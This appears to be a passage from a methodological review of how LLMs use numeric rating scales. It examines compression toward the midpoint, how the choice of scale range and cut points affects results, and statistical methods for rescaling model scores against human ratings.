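Even a small difference like this can matter, because models don't use all numbers equally. In Ansari's experiments, chat models asked for a random number from 1 to 10 picked 7 most often. If they also favor 7 when rating, many answers will fall on the one value where the rules disagree. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues found in *Measuring scalar constructs in social science with LLMs* that scores from direct rating bunch at arbitrary numbers. A cut point next to one of these clusters can move a large share of the answers into a different category.

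The wording of the prompt should determine which of the two rules to use. If the prompt defines +10 as "strongly agree", then +7 is closer to "agree" at +5 than to "strongly agree", and the nearest-point rule makes sense. If +10 means "completely agree", as in the sample prompt, then "strongly agree" is a range below +10 rather than +10 itself. Equal widths are then a reasonable convention, though strong agreement may not begin at +6.

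The rules can also classify decimal scores differently. In the example with k = 0.6, the compressed score of 2.4 became neutral because the model rounded it to 2. If the prompt had accepted decimals, the equal-width rule, with its cut at 2, would have counted 2.4 as "agree", while the nearest-point rule, with its cut at 2.5, would still have called it neutral. A rating can therefore change category after widening because of the cut points, even when the compression is the same.

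Jo and colleagues used three categories of equal width, with cut points at 1/3 and 2/3. They chose three because their shortest scales had only three values and couldn't be divided more finely. They point out that a text changes category if its score moves from 0.30 to 0.36, but not if it moves from 0.70 to 0.95. Categories can exaggerate small shifts and hide large ones, which is a reason to report the scores as well.

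Researchers can also fit the cut points to human judgments. They ask people to sort a sample of texts into the five categories, collect the model's wide-range scores for the same texts, and choose the cut points that most often reproduce the human categories. They then test the cut points on other texts.

Fitted cut points can correct compression. If the model has a compression factor of 0.6 and people place the boundaries at 2 and 6 on the undistorted scale, the best cut points for the model's scores are about 1.2 (0.6 × 2) and 3.6 (0.6 × 6). The table compares the three rules for whole-number scores on the positive side.

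| Rule | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 7 to 10 |
| Nearest point | 0 to 2 | 3 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
| Fitted to human categories, with k = 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 10 |

The compressed scores of 2 and 5 now map to "agree" and "strongly agree", the correct categories for true stances of +4 and +8. Some borderline cases will still be wrong, because true stances of +6 and +7 both round to 4 after compression.

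The correction comes from the human judgments, and the wide range makes it possible to apply. On the short scale, a true stance of +4 is recorded as 0, the same as a truly neutral one, and no cut point can separate them. Moving the cut points inwards has the same effect as stretching the scores, so it too depends on the compression being the same in the new material as in the sample.

The majority human label is a better target for fitting cut points than the average label, which could pull a model's scores away from the ends of the scale. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) compares ways of collecting fine-grained ratings from people, using political statements that seven annotators had each labelled from −2 (very conservative) to +2 (very liberal). It uses the average of the seven labels as each statement's reference score. That average reaches +2 only if all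 seven people choose +2. If five choose +2 and two choose +1, the average is 1.71, although the majority label is +2.

Fitting cut points works best for LLM judges, because people can read and label the same texts. *IssueBench* used 500 responses with human stance labels to compare 13 models and 8 prompt designs as judges. Researchers could also use a sample like that to fit cut points. For a model's own opinion of the car ban, people could label only its written arguments, so fitting cut points to those labels would require assuming that the arguments and the ratings express the same stance.

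### Signed and unsigned scales

A scale from −10 to +10 has as many points as one from 0 to 20, but people may understand them differently. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, including a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which people rated how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent values, −5 to 0, when it ran from −5 to +5.

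In 1995, O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues tested a question with clear opposites, because "not at all successful" could mean either a lack of success or failure. They asked whether television adverts were much more or much less entertaining than the programmes. Negative numbers on the scale again moved answers towards the high end. In 2007, Tourangeau and colleagues found the same shift on both unipolar and bipolar scales.

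Bottoni and Aizpurua found the opposite. They analysed face-to-face interviews conducted in 2015 with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Each person rated the effects of climate change on five targets, such as people in their country or the natural environment. The scale always ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", but it was numbered from 0 to 10 for about half of the respondents and from −5 to +5 for the rest.

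On the question about people in the world, 82% of the signed-scale group chose a value below the midpoint, compared with 71% of the group using the scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was the lowest possible value on the signed scale, but 2 on the scale from 0 to 10. Average ratings were lower on the signed scale for all five questions, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Bottoni and Aizpurua expected the signed scale to produce more midpoint answers, but it produced fewer.

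The researchers suggest that negative numbers encouraged people to express how serious they thought climate change was. A signed scale may instead make people think first about which side they are on, which would fit both this result and the 1991 one. Most people considered themselves fairly successful and the effects of climate change bad, and in each case the signed scale moved answers further in the direction they already leaned. Neither experiment tested this idea, and the 2015 samples in Portugal and Great Britain were not fully random.

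Renumbering a scale can change people's answers even when none of the numbers are negative. Bottoni and Aizpurua also describe a Pew Research experiment that renumbered a left–right scale from 0–6 to 1–7. People chose the midpoint less often and the lower end more often on the 1–7 version, although both versions had seven points and the same wording.

A signed scale is convenient for statements that people can agree or disagree with, because 0 naturally means neutral. It suits a unipolar quality such as toxicity less well. Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for such qualities, because on signed scales the models seemed to use 0 rather than the lowest number to mean "not toxic". A harmless comment rated 0 on a scale from −10 to +10 has a normalised score of 0.5, which maps back to the middle category.

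The human experiments show that changing from a 1–5 scale to a −10 to +10 scale alters both the number of points and the signs. Comparing −2 to +2 with −10 to +10 would isolate the effect of the number of points. None of the experiments shows whether a signed scale would make a model's ratings more or less extreme.

### Published uses

No published study of models' stances appears to have widened its rating range with the stated aim of avoiding central tendency and then mapped the scores back. Several have used parts of this method for other reasons.

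*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tests whether models steer their advice towards their own opinions. Two LLM judges score each response from −4 (strongly backing one stance) to +4 (strongly backing the other), and the final score is the average of the two. The researchers then flip signs where needed so that a positive score means the response supports the side the model chose when forced to pick one. They keep the numeric scores rather than sorting them into categories. The judges' scores were within one point of each other in 97.7% of cases, but judges that compress their scores in the same way would agree just as closely.

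*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), an earlier study of ideology, used a model to score legislators and texts numerically, and the scores agreed closely with the results of established methods. To compare such scores across different ranges, a researcher can standardise them by expressing each as a distance from the average in standard deviations. This removes any uniform compression but also the original midpoint, so a positive score on a left–right scale means only that a legislator is to the right of the sample's average.

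Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, converted words into numbers instead. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then had each model classify its own description from "very negative" to "very positive". After trying sets of three, four and five labels, they chose the prompt design that produced the fewest invalid answers. They assigned the five labels equally spaced scores from 0 to 1. This reverses the nearest-point scheme, and it can't recover any detail that the five labels missed.

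*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the only political study here that gives midpoint bias as the reason for its method, uses written verdicts instead of a wider scale. Each model simulates a lawmaker and judges in one sentence whether a compromise statement represents the lawmaker's position. Software then scores each verdict by comparing it with five reference sentences.

Researchers who use LLM judges have come closer to the full procedure. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compares scales of 1–5, 1–7 and 1–10 and adopts 1–10. The stated reason is to draw finer distinctions between arguments, not to counter the avoidance of extreme ratings. The 1–10 scale also has no whole-number midpoint.

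The study by Sato and colleagues comes closest to this method, because it changed the range to reduce the overuse of certain scores. Their prompt asked for translation quality on "a continuous scale" between a minimum and a maximum, and described only the two ends. They compared the scores with human ones and did not map them back to categories. Changing the range worked better than the other remedies they tried, but they call it heuristic because they had no rule for predicting which range would work best. They recommend tuning the range for each task, which requires human scores for comparison.

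## Does a wider range correct the bias in practice?

Widening the range changes the scores models give, but no test so far shows that it reliably restores missing extreme scores. Several studies have compared narrow and wide ranges on the same material. Most measured consistency, crowding on one value, or agreement with people, and central tendency affects these only indirectly.

### Changing only the number of points

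Jo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 16 scales that varied in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether the numbers were signed, and in whether answers were whole numbers or decimals. Five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

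To isolate the effect of length, the researchers compared scales with the same sign and format, such as −2 to +2 and −10 to +10 in whole numbers. They normalised the scores and sorted them into three categories of equal width. Changing the length moved a text's score by 0.098 on average, about a tenth of the scale, and put 18.2% of texts in a different category. The longer scales also had more verbal labels, which may explain part of the effect.

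The effect was larger when models had to answer in whole numbers. Scores then moved by 0.128 and 21.5% of texts changed category, compared with 0.068 and 14.9% when the prompt allowed decimals. Rounding explains part of this gap. Suppose a rater places a sentence at −2.8 on the scale from −10 to +10. This rounds to −3, which falls in the centre category. The same judgment on the scale from −2 to +2 is −0.56, which rounds to −1 and falls in the left category.

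If true positions were spread evenly along the scale, rounding alone would move scores by about 0.087 and change the category of about 13% of texts, averaged over all pairs of scale lengths. The models' figures are higher, so they probably did more than round a fixed judgment to the nearest available number. The decimal results are clearer evidence, because a rater who used decimals freely and consistently would never change category, yet the models did so for about one text in seven. They often gave whole numbers even when they could use decimals.

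How often scores changed category depended more on the task than on the model. Between 29% and 40% of toxicity scores changed category, depending on whether the length, sign or format was changed, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Sentiment may have been the most stable because most film reviews are clearly positive or negative, which keeps their scores away from the cut points.

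Jo and colleagues also tested whether the models were inconsistent because the criteria were vague. They wrote a second prompt with a detailed rubric, which for political leaning covered subjects such as economic policy, social values and support for a party. The rubric made almost no difference, changing sensitivity to each kind of scale change by at most 0.007. It described what evidence to look for at each end of the scale and in the middle, but not how much evidence separates a 6 from an 8. This may be why it helped less than the scored examples and comparison data did with clock drawings and typing results.

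More reasoning also had little effect. Moving three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting reduced the average shift from a change in length by only 0.006, and did not measurably reduce the share of texts that changed category. For Qwen3.8 27B, that share rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

All these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If a sentence scores 0.5 on a narrow range and 0.7 on a wider one, the difference doesn't show which score is better. If the wider range corrected central tendency, its scores would differ from those on the narrow range, and the difference would count as inconsistency in this experiment.

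### Political texts in the middle

The political scores come closest to a test of central tendency. On each of the 16 scales, including the 21-point ones, the models put between 44% and 67% of the sentences in the centre category, although only 19% of the sentences had a human label of "centre".

Many of the centre scores were probably correct, even though that gap looks like strong central tendency. The human labels describe the news outlet that published each sentence, not the sentence itself. A left-leaning newspaper also prints neutral sentences, and some sentences in the sample weren't about politics. The prompt also included an instruction to choose the midpoint when the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear.

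Agreement with the outlet labels fell as whole-number scales got longer. Jo and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three categories equally. The average score fell from 0.58 on the 3-point scale to 0.48 on the 21-point scale.

Part of the reason may be how scores are mapped back to categories. A model that detects a slight lean to the left has to answer "left" or "neutral" on the 3-point scale. On the 21-point scale it can answer −2, but equal-width categories count everything from −3 to +3 as the centre. Even if the model uses the scale sensibly, a wider range can therefore make a position look more moderate after mapping back, which is the opposite of what a researcher trying to recover strong opinions intends.

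Longer scales were better for film reviews. The models' rankings of the reviews correlated least with the human ranking on the 3-point whole-number scales, at 0.87 to 0.90, and the correlation reached 0.95 on other scales. Three values are too few to separate a mildly favourable review from an enthusiastic one. This result supports using more than three points, but it is little evidence on whether 21 are better than five.

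### Crowding on a few scores

A wider range offers more values, but a model may keep using the same few. Sato and colleagues tested this by asking four small chat models to score English–German translations and English grammar corrections on ranges of 1–5, 0–9 and 1–100. The table shows the results for grammar. Kurtosis is higher when scores cluster around one value, and correlation is measured against human scores.

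| Model | Kurtosis: 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 | Correlation: 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

All four models' scores were least crowded on the narrowest range. Widening the range from 1–5 to 1–100 increased the crowding in every model and didn't improve any model's correlation with the human scores. Qwen2's scores agreed best with the human scores on the 0–9 range.

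The translation results were less uniform. The 1–5 range produced less crowding than 0–9 in three of the four models, with Qwen2 again the exception. Gemma's correlation with human scores was highest on 1–100, but only 0.14, up from 0.08 on 0–9. Llama 3 and Qwen2 had their highest correlations on 0–9, at 0.35 and 0.38. The best range depended on the model and the task, and in most cases it was not the widest.

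These results agree with 2024 work by Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara. According to Sato and colleagues, the three researchers found that LLM judges became less accurate as the range widened, and cautioned that a wide range might lead models to overuse certain numbers. They did not test that link, so Sato and colleagues measured crowding and accuracy together. Their test used older models, so it doesn't show whether current ones have the same problem. It also measured crowding anywhere on the scale, so a range that reduced crowding might still not bring back extreme scores.

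### Agreement with human raters

If compression pulls a judge's scores away from human scores, and a wider range reduces compression, then widening the range should improve agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in January 2026, tested agreement on ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on all three ranges. The items came equally from six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and open-ended answers.

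The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC is lower when one set is a uniformly compressed version of the other. For example, if a judge has a compression factor of 0.6 but otherwise matches the human scores and has the same average, its correlation with them is 1 but its ICC is about 0.88. The ICC is therefore a reasonable way to look for a reduction in compression.

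The table's first two columns of results compare the students' average score for each item with the models' average. The last two show how reliable each group's average was.

| Range | Human–model ICC | Average gap, as a share of the range | Reliability of students | Reliability of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

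Agreement was highest on the narrowest range, 0–5, and lowest on 0–10. On 0–100 it recovered most of the way, to only 0.013 below its level on 0–5, so it didn't decline steadily as the range widened.

The students changed ranges along with the models, so a fall in agreement could come from either group. Much of the fall on 0–10 seems to come from the six men. The reliability of their average fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's barely changed. The models' agreement with the men fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and their agreement with the women fell from 0.831 to 0.805. The models' own reliability was highest on 0–10. A cleaner test would compare the models' scores on every range with one fixed set of human scores.

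The best range also varied by task and model. Agreement was highest on 0–5 for four of the six benchmarks, on 0–100 for sentence similarity, and on 0–10 for open-ended answers, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Mistral 7B's agreement with the students rose from 0.596 on 0–5 to 0.643 on 0–100, while DeepSeek v3.2's fell from 0.696 to 0.624.

The raters could use fractions on every range, so a judge that avoided 5 could still give a score just below it. The results are therefore better evidence of how the numbers on the scale affect ratings than of the benefit of having more points.

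The study also compared each model's normalised scores across the three ranges on the full benchmarks (5,497 items). Scores for toxicity and moral choices were nearly the same on all three, with average ICCs of 0.949 and 0.958. Scores for open-ended answers agreed less, with an average ICC of 0.740 and only 0.479 for Mistral. Toxicity was one of the most stable tasks here but the least stable for Jo and colleagues, so the subject of a rating doesn't by itself predict how much the range will affect the scores.

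### The numbers matter as well as the width

A scale from −10 to +10 has more points than one from −2 to +2, but it also uses different numbers for the same positions. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) studied the effect of changing the numbers alone. Models rated the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. A model that treated these scales as equivalent would rank the summaries the same way on each.

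The models' agreement with human ratings changed with the score range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.426 on the 3–7 scale and 0.257 on the 2–6 scale. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was highest on the 1–5 scale, at 0.468, and lowest on the 2–6 scale, at 0.313. Fujinuma calls this sensitivity score-range bias.

Part of the cause is a preference for particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models mostly answered the midpoint, 4, which looks like central tendency. The smaller Qwen models favoured 2 on both the 0–4 scale, where it is the midpoint, and the 2–6 scale, where it is the lowest score. A researcher who used only the 0–4 scale could have mistaken the Qwen models' 2s for central tendency. Some of the 2s on the 2–6 scale may not be real answers, though, because Fujinuma gave the lowest score to any reply that the software couldn't read.

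Fujinuma reduced the bias with contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model from the same family to identify the family's shared habits. For each possible score, the software calculates

log p(main) − λ log p(assistant)

Here p(main) is the probability the main model gives to a score, p(assistant) is the probability the smaller model gives to it, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction. The software picks the score with the highest result, which is also the score with the highest value of p(main) / p(assistant)^λ.

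Suppose the main model assigns probabilities of 50% to a 2 and 40% to a 3, and the assistant assigns them 70% and 20%. Without the correction, the answer is 2. With λ = 0.5, the 2 scores 0.5/√0.7 = 0.60 and the 3 scores 0.4/√0.2 = 0.89, so the answer becomes 3. Because the main model's preference for 2 is weaker than the assistant's, the method treats it as mostly bias.

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings before and after the correction. The assistant was Llama 3.2 1B for the Llama model and Qwen2.5 3B for the Qwen model.

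| Scale | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, corrected | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

For Qwen, the average rose by 11.7% in relative terms. Nearly all of that gain came from the two scales on which it had done badly, and its result on the usual 1–5 scale hardly changed. Llama improved on two scales and got slightly worse on the others. (The text of the paper gives a smaller average gain for Llama, from 0.330 to 0.352.)

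The correction can also penalise correct scores when the assistant model is often right. This happened when Fujinuma used a larger assistant, Qwen2.5 7B, with the 14B model, and the correlation on the 1–5 scale was only 0.282. The method also requires probabilities from two related models, which many commercial services don't provide.

On the 2–6 scale, the corrected scores were distributed more like the human ones. But the main results are rank correlations, which can't detect compression. The experiment mainly shows that a change in results after widening a range may come from the new numbers rather than the extra points.

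### Fine scales and coarse answers

A model may not make fine distinctions even when the prompt allows any decimal. For *DimStance*, Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,365 texts in five languages about politics and the environment. People rated each text's attitude towards a particular target, such as nuclear energy, from 1 (highly negative) to 9 (highly positive), and how calm or agitated it was, also from 1 to 9. Each reference score was the average of five people's ratings.

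Becker and colleagues then asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 to predict both scores on a continuous scale. When the researchers plotted one score against the other, the models' answers formed a coarse grid in every language, while the human averages spread out smoothly. Models that the researchers had trained to output a number directly, without writing it as text, also gave smooth scores. The researchers attribute the grid to language models writing numbers token by token.

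They argue that coarse answers do the most harm when real differences are small, as in the Chinese texts, where most attitudes were mild. On those texts, the typical error for the two ratings combined was 1.04 to 1.49 points for the prompted models, which had seen 16 examples, and 0.68 to 0.80 for the trained models, which had seen 1,091.

Rounding can't explain most of that difference. If the best trained model had rounded all its predictions to whole numbers, its error would have risen from 0.68 to only about 0.79. The prompted models must also have put many texts in the wrong part of the scale, which is easy to do without knowing how mild the texts are as a group. In Nigerian Pidgin, the prompted models had smaller errors than several of the trained models despite their coarse answers.

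The comparison also favours finely graded scores, because the average of five people's ratings can take many more values than one person's rating. Averaging several replies from a model might produce some of the values it otherwise skips, provided the replies vary. The practical way to check a wider range is to count how many different values the model uses.

### Ratings of a model's own reactions

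In all the studies above, models judged material given to them. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, instead asked for first-person ratings, which are closer to stated opinions. Ten models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers treat the answers as prompted reports, not as evidence that the models feel anything.

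Some models gave ratings at or near the top of this 101-point scale. When each sum appeared in a separate prompt, Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at or very near +50. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning £1 was about +48. These results are evidence against a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings, but they don't show that the wide range produced the high ratings, because Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the questions on a narrow scale.

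When two of the models were given all the sums in one prompt, their ratings changed greatly, even though the range of the scale stayed the same. According to the fitted curves, Kimi K2.5's rating for winning £12 rose from about +30 to the top of the scale, while GPT-5 nano's fell from about +40 to about +18. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano used the amount of money as the rating, giving +12 for a win of £12 and −12 for a loss of £12.

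Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unbounded scale, though they identify this as a possible check. When models rated one sum of money at a time, their ratings rose steeply for small sums and then levelled off. The fixed ends of the scale could have caused some of this flattening, since a model that gives +50 to a £6 win cannot rate a £12 win any higher. They doubt that the scale explains the whole pattern, because most models rated wins more strongly than equal losses, and a symmetrical scale would not explain that difference. Repeating the task with a wider scale would show how much of the flattening remains.

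### Missing extremes in stated opinions

None of these studies shows that a wider range restores missing extremes in a model's stated opinions. The experiments that varied the range had models judge translations, summaries, news sentences and other material, and the one that collected first-person ratings used a single range. Results from judging don't necessarily apply to opinions, because the causes may differ. A judge that doesn't give the top score may be unsure how good a summary has to be to earn it, while a model that answers +1 on a car ban may be following its developer's policy on political neutrality. Adding points to the scale would address neither cause.

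A direct test would have a model rate the same opinion statements on scales from −2 to +2 and from −10 to +10. Both scales would use the same words at the ends and the middle and allow only whole numbers. If the model avoids endpoints and so gives some strong opinions +1 on the short scale, the long scale should separate the statements that scored +1 into mild scores such as +4 and strong ones such as +9.

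That separation would still need an outside check, because a model might scatter its answers over the extra numbers or favour a number such as 8 for no good reason. People could read the model's written arguments on each statement without seeing its ratings, and judge how one-sided the arguments are. If the statements rated +9 also produced the most one-sided arguments, the wide range would have recovered real differences in strength. If the arguments were equally one-sided for statements rated +4 and +9, the extra points would only have made the ratings look more precise.

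## Can scores be rescaled after they are collected?

Rescaling applies a formula to collected scores, usually to move them away from the midpoint. Unlike a wider scale, it can undo proportional compression, but only if the researcher knows how strong the compression is. The researcher can't work this out from the scores alone, so every method relies on outside information or an assumption.

### Stretching without outside information

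Min–max stretching needs nothing but the scores. It moves the lowest score in a set to the bottom of the scale, the highest to the top, and the rest in proportion. On a scale from a to b,

new score = a + (b − a)(r − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score)

If a model's scores run from −4 to +4 on a scale from −10 to +10, the formula multiplies them all by 2.5. This is a good correction if the model's true positions reach both ends of the scale, but if all of its opinions are mild, the formula still turns the lowest and highest scores into extreme ones.

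Min–max stretching can make a model's agreement look like disagreement. A model that gives ten statements scores of 6, 7 and 8 agrees with all of them. Stretching turns the 6s into −10, the 7s into 0 and the 8s into +10, so the model seems to completely oppose the statements it scored 6.

Standardising uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole set, so it depends less on two extreme scores:

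standardised score = (r − mean)/standard deviation

Standardising each model's scores removes proportional compression even if the compression factor k is unknown, but it also removes real differences in strength of opinion. Suppose one model scores four statements −4, −2, +2 and +4, and another scores them −8, −4, +4 and +8. Their standardised scores are identical, whether the second model has stronger opinions or just compresses them less.

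### Reversing a known compression

If the researcher knows k, reversing the compression formula gives the true position:

θ = m + (r − m)/k

In the earlier example, k was 0.6 and the true stances were +4 and +8 on the scale from −10 to +10. The model answered +2 and +5. Dividing by 0.6 gives 3.3 and 8.3, which fall in the correct categories, "agree" and "strongly agree". On the scale from −2 to +2, the same stances produced scores of 0 and +1, which become 0 and 1.67. The weaker stance is still scored as neutral because 0 divided by 0.6 is 0.

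| Method, with k = 0.6 | True stance of +4 | True stance of +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Short scale only | 0, neutral | +1, agree |
| Wide scale only | +2, neutral | +5, agree |
| Short scale, rescaled | 0, neutral | 1.67, strongly agree |
| Wide scale, rescaled | 3.3, agree | 8.3, strongly agree |

Only the wide scale and rescaling together get both categories right. The wide scale keeps the two stances apart from a neutral one, and rescaling moves them back to their correct positions. Rescaling the short scale also creates a new error. A true +1 on that scale shrinks to 0.6, rounds to +1 and is rescaled to 1.67, which counts as "strongly agree". The only possible results are −1.67, 0 and +1.67, so no score can come out as plain "agree".

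Combining a wide scale with rescaling fails if the model answers only in multiples of five. The compressed stances of 2.4 and 4.8 would then become 0 and 5, and rescaling would again leave the first neutral. The combination also fails if the model avoids only the end values. In the clock-drawing study, a correction with k = 0.6 would turn GPT-5's 4s into 5s. This would correct the scores of many drawings that deserved a 5, but it would also raise every correctly scored 4 to a 5.

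### Estimating the compression

The pair of models with identical standardised scores also shows why k can't be worked out from the scores alone. Scores of −4, −2, +2 and +4 could be accurate reports of mild opinions, or they could be reports of opinions twice as strong, halved because k = 0.5.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar limit for LLM judges that report the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a judge gives every answer in a new task the same score, and a quarter of the answers are correct in one version of the task but three-quarters are correct in another. Without labels, the two versions look the same, so any correction must give the same probability for both, and that probability will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

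To estimate k, a researcher needs items whose positions are already known. Suppose four reference statements belong at −8, −4, +4 and +8, and the model scores them −5, −2, +3 and +5. The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 0.625, which is the estimate of k. The scores average 0.25 instead of 0, so the model also has a slight leniency, c. The correction becomes

θ = m + (r − m − c)/k

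and a score of 5 becomes (5 − 0.25)/0.625 = 7.6. For an LLM judge, human ratings can supply the known positions. For a model's own opinions, the only candidates are control statements, which the model may treat differently from disputed ones.

### What stretching does to random error

Dividing by k enlarges random error as well as real differences. If a model's repeated answers to a statement have a standard deviation of 1 point, dividing them by 0.6 raises the standard deviation to 1.67. The researcher then needs about 2.8 times as many answers to estimate the average as precisely as before.

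For mild opinions, the extra noise from rescaling can outweigh the benefit. With k = 0.6, a true +2 is only 0.8 points too low before rescaling. If single answers vary by 1 point, rescaling reduces their typical error only for true scores more than about 3.3 points from zero.

If the compression comes from sensible hedging, reversing it makes individual scores less accurate. The hedging rater described earlier had an average squared error of 1.2. Dividing that rater's distances from the mean by 0.6 recovers the unhedged impressions, whose average squared error is 2.

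Researchers with human ratings often fit the line in the other direction, to predict the human score from the model's. This minimises the average squared error but may not restore the extremes. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 5, k is 0.6, and the model's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 3. Reversing the compression multiplies each score's distance from the mean by 1.67, while the line that predicts best multiplies it by 0.83, compressing the scores further. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the reversed scores have a standard deviation of 7.1, which means too many extremes, and the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, which means too few.

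*NaiAD* (2026), a dataset for research on advertising in models' answers, describes this squeezing in corrections that minimise squared error. To undo it, *NaiAD* standardises the corrected scores and then rescales them to the mean and standard deviation of a sample of human ratings. In the example above, that would restore the standard deviation to 5. Individual scores can still be inaccurate, because rescaling doesn't remove the noise.

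### Matching the whole distribution

Quantile matching goes further and copies the whole shape of the human distribution. It replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(r))

Here F_J(r) is the share of the judge's scores at or below r, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score that has the same share of human scores at or below it. Unlike a linear rescaling, this mapping can stretch one part of the scale and shrink another.

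Suppose a judge gives 100 texts ten 2s, eighty 3s and ten 4s, while people give them ten 1s, twenty 2s, forty 3s, twenty 4s and ten 5s. Rescaling turns the judge's 2s into 1s and its 4s into 5s, which matches the human counts at both ends. But the eighty 3s must all get the same new score, because nothing in the scores separates them. The formula uses the top of their group, the 90th percentile, where the human score is 4, so they all become 4s. *ActTraitBench* (2026), which uses quantile matching to compare judges' scores of models' personality traits with human norms, instead averages the human scores over a band of percentiles. Averaging over the whole band of tied scores would leave the 3s at 3.

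The human ratings must also be of comparable items. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) matches a judge's scores to the ratings the same user gave in other conversations, which assumes that the new conversations are about as good as the old ones. Matching a model's opinions to a population's requires the much stronger assumption that the model's opinions are as varied as people's. If the model's opinions are actually moderate, quantile matching will make some of them as extreme as the public's.

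A realistic distribution is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. No model came closer to the human distributions of packs bought than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every condition. That baseline had the right overall shape but no information about what changed people's choices.

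### Comparisons of correction methods

The broadest test is by Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They applied 17 corrections to the scores of four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets with five-point scales. They fitted each correction to human ratings and tested it on the 30% of items they had set aside.

The table shows three of the corrections. The distance between distributions is the average number of points that scores would have to move for the judge's distribution to match the human one. The uncorrected figures are approximate because they come from the reported percentage changes.

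| Correction | Average error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Linear regression reduced the error by more than a quarter but barely changed the shape of the distribution, as expected from a method that minimises error. Quantile matching improved both the error and the shape.

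Median scaling did worst of all 17 methods on each of these measures. It has the same form as the linear inverse, with the judge's median in place of the midpoint, but its poor results are not strong evidence against reversing a known compression. Median scaling leaves the judge's median score unchanged, so it can't correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall. It also chooses its stretching factor by minimising error, which can squeeze the scores. Linear regression also minimises error but adds a constant, and it did far better.

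The corrections did not improve the judges' ranking of the items. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 before and after correction. Every method also did poorly on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, which uses different scoring criteria for each item. A single correction can't fit a judge whose errors change from item to item. But the corrections needed few labels, as using 200 labelled examples typically gave about the same error as using the full set.

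In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) examined how the best correction method depends on the number of labels. One method fits a Bayesian straight line, starting from a loose assumption that the judge is accurate and updating it with labelled items. The other, score transport, trains a small neural network to move each judge score to its corrected value, and this correction can follow a curve. Distribution mismatch in the table is zero when the corrected and reference scores have the same distribution.

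| Correction | Labelled items | Average error | Distribution mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Score transport | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Score transport | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

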